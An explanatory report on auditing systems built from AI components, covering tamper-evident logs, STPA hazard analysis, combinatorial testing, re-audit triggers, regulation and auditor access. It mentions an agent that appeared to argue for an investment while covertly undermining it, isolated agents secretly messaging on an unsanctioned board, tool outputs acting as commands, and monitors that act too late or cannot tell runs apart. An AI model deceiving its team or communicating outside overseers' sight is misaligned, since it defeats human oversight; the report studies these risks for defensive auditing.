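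A record of the system's actions can have one of four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so a changed entry no longer matches the code in the next one. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it. In tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is very little compared with the time a language model usually takes to answer.

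### Faults that have not yet caused a known failure

Even if an auditor attributes every past failure correctly, the system may contain other faults, because attribution begins with a run that somebody has recognised as a failure. Zhang and colleagues filtered their successful runs because these may contain mistakes that a later agent repaired or a lenient test overlooked. An auditor who reads only failed runs never sees those mistakes. Other faults may have had no effect yet. If a fault causes a failure in one run out of 10,000, there is a 61 percent chance that 5,000 runs include no such failure.

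The rule of the earliest decisive step also hides faults in the runs an auditor does examine, because the auditor reports only one step per run. In the bicycle study, the auditor would report the researcher's missing month, and the engineers might fix the researcher. But the orchestrator could still publish reports without a check, so the next mistake by any agent could get through.

An auditor can still use a list of past causes to estimate the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. Suppose the auditor has correctly traced 50 failures, and 12 of them have causes that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts that chance at about 12 in 50, or 24 percent. The method assumes that the system and its use stay the same, so it no longer applies once engineers start making repairs.

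Current methods may mislead an auditor about which component caused a failure. In RehabTeam, the single evaluator correctly identified the faults in only 3 of 180 runs in which the doctor, the first agent in the chain, was at fault. It usually blamed a later component or reported no fault. An auditor who counted its verdicts would conclude that the doctor rarely made mistakes. The agents' own votes can also miss some faults. In one TradingAgents fault, the agent assigned to argue for an investment appeared to do so while undermining the case. The full POIROT protocol identified that agent in 3 of 51 runs.

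## What should an audit of the whole system cover?

An auditor also has to look for faults that have not yet caused a failure. A practical order is to draw the system as it actually runs, use the drawing to find hazards, choose tests that run the modules together, and decide in advance which changes will require reopening the audit. The delivery robot is simple enough to illustrate all four steps.

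### Drawing the system that is running

A control structure is a diagram of which components command others and which report back. As a table, the robot's looks like this:

| Component | What it commands | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Destinations, restarts after a stop, the stopping threshold | Position and alarms |
| Route planner | Speed and direction | Distance from the estimator, position |
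| Supervisor | Stop | Distance from the estimator, speed |
| Motor controller | Power to the motors and brakes | Commands from the planner and supervisor, wheel speed |

An audit should cover the reports that components send back as thoroughly as the commands they receive. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator in Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a halt, but the simulator's software didn't reproduce this. Without that signal, the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals would not have corrected the fault in the software.

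A design diagram shows what the engineers planned, which may not be what they built. To check it, an auditor can list the programs running on the robot, record the messages between them and find out which program produced each value. Suppose the diagram shows the supervisor receiving the robot's speed from the wheel sensors, but the recorded messages show that it receives the planner's commanded speed instead. The two speeds are equal on a level floor, but on a downward ramp the planner may command 1.5 metres per second while the robot rolls at 1.8. The supervisor then orders a stop at 1.05 metres, but the robot needs 0.36 + 1.08 = 1.44 metres, even if the brakes work as well as they do on a level floor.

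The auditor should also look for undeclared channels, which are ways one component can affect another that the diagram does not show. One example is the processor that the robot's planner and supervisor share. Leveson and Thomas give another, from an aircraft whose battery malfunctioned in 2013. A control system was supposed to open valves and clear the smoke, but the same malfunction shut down the unit that powered the control system.

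Auditors can search for such channels by disturbing one component at a time, for example by giving the planner a very complicated route, and checking whether anything changes in a component that the diagram doesn't connect to it. A system with six components needs at least six disturbances, while testing every pair would take 15 experiments. This search can miss a channel that opens only in rare conditions, such as when a disk is full.

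Language-model agents have many more possible channels. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's software often adds a tool's output to the text the model works from, so one output can influence all the reasoning that follows. A web page shown in the diagram as a source of information may therefore act as a source of commands. Agents can also communicate through any file, database or website that one can write to and another can read. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board in July.

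### Finding the hazards

Hazard analysis comes before testing because testers can only check requirements that somebody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The mistakes were in the requirements or in earlier steps. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not properly addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor.

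System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT has been developing since 2004, is a method for finding missing requirements. It covers accidents in which every component works as specified. Leveson and Thomas describe a car ferry in Washington state that arrived in port with rental cars nobody could drive off. The rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, and the ferry's movement had triggered it.

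STPA has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards (states of the system that could lead to them).
2. Draw the control structure.
3. For each command, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Find out what could cause each unsafe command.

For the robot, the losses include injuries to people. One hazard is that the robot is moving and has too little room to stop. Another is that it is standing in an escape route. In the third step, the auditor considers four kinds of unsafe command. The command may be missing, someone or something may give it when it is unsafe, it may come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it may last too long or not long enough. For "stop", the result might be:

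| Kind of unsafe command | Example | Possible cause | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The robot does not stop before a glass door | The camera measures the distance to the wall behind the glass | A second sensor that detects glass |
| Given when unsafe | The robot stops in a fire exit during an alarm | The supervisor has no information about escape routes | People can push a stopped robot aside |
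| Mistimed | The brakes act after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2 | The planner is keeping the shared processor busy | Reserved processor time for the supervisor |
| Wrong duration | The robot moves off while someone is kneeling in front of it | The person is below the camera's view | The robot waits until a low-mounted sonar also shows a clear path |

The fire exit is the least obvious entry because stopping, the robot's safe fallback, is itself the danger, and it could happen with every module working. This run would pass a test of whether the robot stops in time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a similar example for learned systems, an output check that suppresses correct answers.

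A new requirement can introduce new hazards. If people must be able to push a stopped robot, its brakes have to release, and it might then roll down a ramp. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about aircraft, where engineers who add a fire suppression system must then consider what happens if it fails. The auditor therefore repeats the analysis with each new requirement until no new hazards appear. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that every requirement from STPA can be traced to a hazard and a loss. If someone later proposes removing the sonar to save money, they can check the table to see why it is there.

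### Does STPA find more than checking the parts?

Older methods mostly look for component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part could fail and work upwards to the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and other researchers have had more mixed results.

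Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Every group used three safety analysis techniques, applying each to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system).

| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
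|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students reported 36 percent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23 percent longer. The extra time contradicts the claim of much lower cost, at least for beginners. STPA's advantage in yield is also uncertain, because there were only three sessions per method and a longer list of requirements is not necessarily more useful. The shares in the first column add up to 100 percent, so they show how the students' reports were distributed among the methods, not how many of the real hazards each method found.

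*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns drivers of a collision and then brakes, and got similar results. The US nuclear regulator (the NRC) considers STPA potentially more effective than FMEA or fault trees for hazards with systemic causes, and notes that research independent of STPA's developers supports this. Clark (2019), of Sandia National Laboratories, reports that a study sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute found no single method adequate for the hazards of digital control systems. Sandia responded by combining STPA with fault trees. An auditor of the robot could also combine methods, using FMEA for broken parts, such as a worn brake pad, and STPA for the commands.

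The result also depends on who does the analysis, because the analysts decide what counts as a loss and where the system ends. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Comparing two teams' lists of hazards can also help estimate how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it found about half of all hazards, there are about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about five. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams overlook the same difficult hazards, as the programmers of the 27 missile-defence programs did with difficult inputs, the number missed is higher.

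### STPA for AI agents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a generic AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. In its control structure, a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent all affect the company's code. One unsafe command it identifies is an order to shut down the agent that comes after the agent has already produced something harmful. This could happen even if no component is broken, since the team might have recognised the danger in time but needed someone else's approval, or the warning might have been waiting in a queue.

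They used a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to look for dangers that arise from ordinary variations in how people and programs work. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring systems that examine an agent's session after it has finished, so a risk score may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code. The reviewer also reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and may confirm what the agent intended instead of judging the code it wrote.

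The analysis relies on public documents, so it shows what could go wrong in such a company, not what does. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest possible causes and describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. They dropped one suspected danger because the controls they had assumed made it unrealistic, and another because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

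*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that itself carries out STPA. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model, two documents credited to different model versions, rules that change between runs, and a report emailed before errors are resolved. The last is a mistimed command, which a fixed shell around the model could prevent.

Listing the losses to prevent, STPA's first step, can be harder for AI systems than for aircraft. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), engineers have traditionally used the method where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash. People may disagree about whether a slightly misleading trend in the bicycle report counts as a loss. The auditor has to settle this with the report's users first, because the later steps only cover causes of the listed losses.

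### Testing combinations of conditions

An auditor can draw test conditions from the causes in the STPA table. For the robot, an auditor might choose ten conditions that can each be present or absent: a dark corridor, a glass door, a wet floor, a heavy parcel, a ramp, a busy processor, a low battery, an outdated map, a dirty lens and a second robot nearby. These have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. Testing them all at half an hour each would take almost 13 working weeks.

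Combinatorial testing requires only that every small group of conditions appears in every possible combination somewhere in the tests. With three conditions, four tests are enough to cover every pair. One test has none of the conditions present, and each of the other three has a different pair present. For any two conditions, these tests include both, neither, and each without the other.

The saving is much greater with ten conditions. They form 120 groups of three, each with eight combinations, so there are 960 combinations to cover. A single test covers 120 of them, one for each group, so at least eight tests are necessary. In practice about 13 are enough, and they would take the auditor less than a day.

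Suppose the engineers have corrected the supervisor's speed reading and raised its stopping threshold to 1.8 metres. A busy processor delays the brakes by 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, and a ramp and a heavy parcel each reduce the deceleration by 0.3 metres per second squared. At full speed, the robot then needs these distances to stop:

| Conditions present | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Busy processor and ramp | 1.69 metres |
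| Busy processor and heavy parcel | 1.69 metres |
| Ramp and heavy parcel | 1.55 metres |
| All three | 2.00 metres |

The robot stops in time with any two of these conditions and crashes with all three. Tests that cover only pairs could miss the crash, but tests that cover every group of three will include one with all three present. That test could still miss the fault if another condition hides it, such as a dirty lens that makes the robot slow down.

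Evidence from conventional software suggests that testing small groups of conditions together catches most faults. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, a single condition triggered 29 to 68 percent of the failures, two or fewer triggered 70 to 97 percent, and three or fewer triggered 89 to 99 percent. No failure needed more than six.

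These figures may not apply to learned modules. A fault in an ordinary program often sits in a branch that runs only when a few specific conditions are true. A vision network combines thousands of pixel values, and its mistake may depend on a reflection at a particular angle, which an on-off condition such as "glass door present" doesn't describe. Carla's autopilot passed a test but collided when researchers restarted it halfway through, and no list of on-off conditions would have distinguished the two runs.

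Random behaviour also makes faults harder to find. If a language-model agent fails in a fifth of runs under some combination of conditions, a single test misses the fault 80 percent of the time. Fourteen repetitions give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating each of 13 tests 14 times takes 182 runs, still far fewer than 1,024. For agents, the conditions can include injected faults, such as a failed tool or an incomplete record.

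Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the exposure to possible harm, so dangerous combinations should not come first. The robot could begin in simulation, continue in an empty corridor with foam obstacles, and only then drive among staff.

### What should reopen the audit?

In *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google stated the principle "changing anything changes everything". A learned model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how the retrained model uses all the others. They extended the principle to training settings, the choice of data and almost any other adjustment.

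Few organisations could afford a complete new audit after every change. It is more practical to record what each piece of evidence depends on and repeat only the parts of the audit that a change affects.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the distance estimator | Its error limits, which the planner and supervisor rely on | Tests on pictures of the building, and all the combination tests |
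| A lower stopping threshold | The proof that the robot stops in time | The calculation, and tests near the threshold |
| A new model or prompt for an orchestrator | How it divides tasks and words its instructions | Routing cases, paired requests and injected faults |
| A new tool for an agent | The control structure | The search for undeclared channels, and the hazard analysis |
| A new building | The estimator's assumptions about its surroundings | The hazard analysis, and tests under the new conditions |

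A list of dependencies will probably have gaps. The BMW experts had been unaware of more than half the dependencies that researchers showed them. So the auditor should also rerun a fixed set of tests on the whole system after any change.

Carlucci and colleagues write that replacing a model is particularly risky because the new model may behave differently as soon as it is deployed, while the monitors around it are still set for the old one. They propose a rule that if a model's abilities exceed what the safeguards cover, the company must either improve the safeguards or restrict the model until the safeguards are sufficient. Engineers could similarly restrict the robot by halving its top speed until they have tested the new estimator. At 0.75 metres per second, with the original delay and deceleration, it stops within 0.34 metres instead of 1.05, so a late stop is much less dangerous.

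Small changes can also add up to harm that none would cause alone. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but Carlucci and colleagues warn that the same pressures drive them all and that they weaken several safeguards at once. An auditor who waits for a major update would miss this, but would catch it earlier with a fixed date for the next audit or a limit on the number of open exceptions. Scheduled tests also help when a supplier changes a model without telling its customers.

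### What do current rules require?

Aviation has the clearest rule about assessing components as part of a larger system. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the American aviation authority certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is non-binding guidance. It asks engineers to derive a learned component's requirements from the subsystem around it, and finally to verify both the component and the integrated subsystem.

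UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a safety case for the complete product. The National Academies describe it as covering design decisions, risk assessments and testing procedures. But Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, point out that UL 4600 gives criteria for judging a safety case but no process or requirements for constructing the argument. Engineers still have to work out how to show that the modules work together.

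Loba and colleagues propose a structure with separate arguments about the product, the development process, compliance with laws and standards, the context of use, and the soundness of the reasoning. The product argument would cover the mismatch between the errors of the robot's estimator and the planner's margin. The context argument would cover the assumption that the building has no glass doors, which an outsider would be more likely to notice there.

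Two international documents for road vehicles are also relevant. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the intended function is inadequate or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. A car camera that can't detect glass would be an example. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, concerns AI in vehicles. Loba and colleagues cite it to support their view that manufacturers need a dedicated safety argument, not just a collection of test reports.

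The EU AI Act sets separate duties for models and for systems. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for all of it, and must explain in the technical documentation how the software components feed into each other. The provider must also agree in writing with most component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and documented the change in the original one.

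These duties address composition fairly directly, but only for high-risk systems. They will not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The system in the bicycle study would probably not count as high-risk. The developer of its language model would have duties, but the company that assembled the agents might have no legal obligation to show that they work together.

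### What access does an outside auditor need?

Carlucci and colleagues' study is a useful test of how much an outsider can learn from public documents. The researchers could draw a plausible control structure and find hazards. But the documents did not identify who held four important responsibilities, including the authority to pause or restrict an AI system. They identified someone who could expand a system's deployment, but no one who could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally, but an outsider can't tell.

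To follow the full procedure, an auditor needs access to the running system, configured as it is for its users. The auditor also needs permission to record messages between modules, disconnect or disturb components, and run tests through the real supervisor. Other requirements are complete logs, a change history with version numbers, and interviews with the people who operate the system, since they may be using it in ways the designers didn't plan.

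Some of the evidence has to cover a period of time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest recording the time between an alarm and an intervention, how much agent-written code each reviewer receives, and how many exceptions are open and for how long. They recommend that companies publish summaries and give the full data to a designated auditor bound by confidentiality, because publishing the details could help attackers.

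Even complete access to a system's records may not be enough for an audit. Li and colleagues prove in their paper on human oversight that a monitor that reads only the internal record can't always be right if two runs leave identical records but differ in whether the system kept to its goal. The same reasoning applies to accidental faults. If the robot's log gives a distance of 6 metres, the robot may be facing a wall 6 metres away or a glass door 1 metre away, and no analysis of the log can distinguish the two. An auditor has to be able to enter the building and measure the distance independently.
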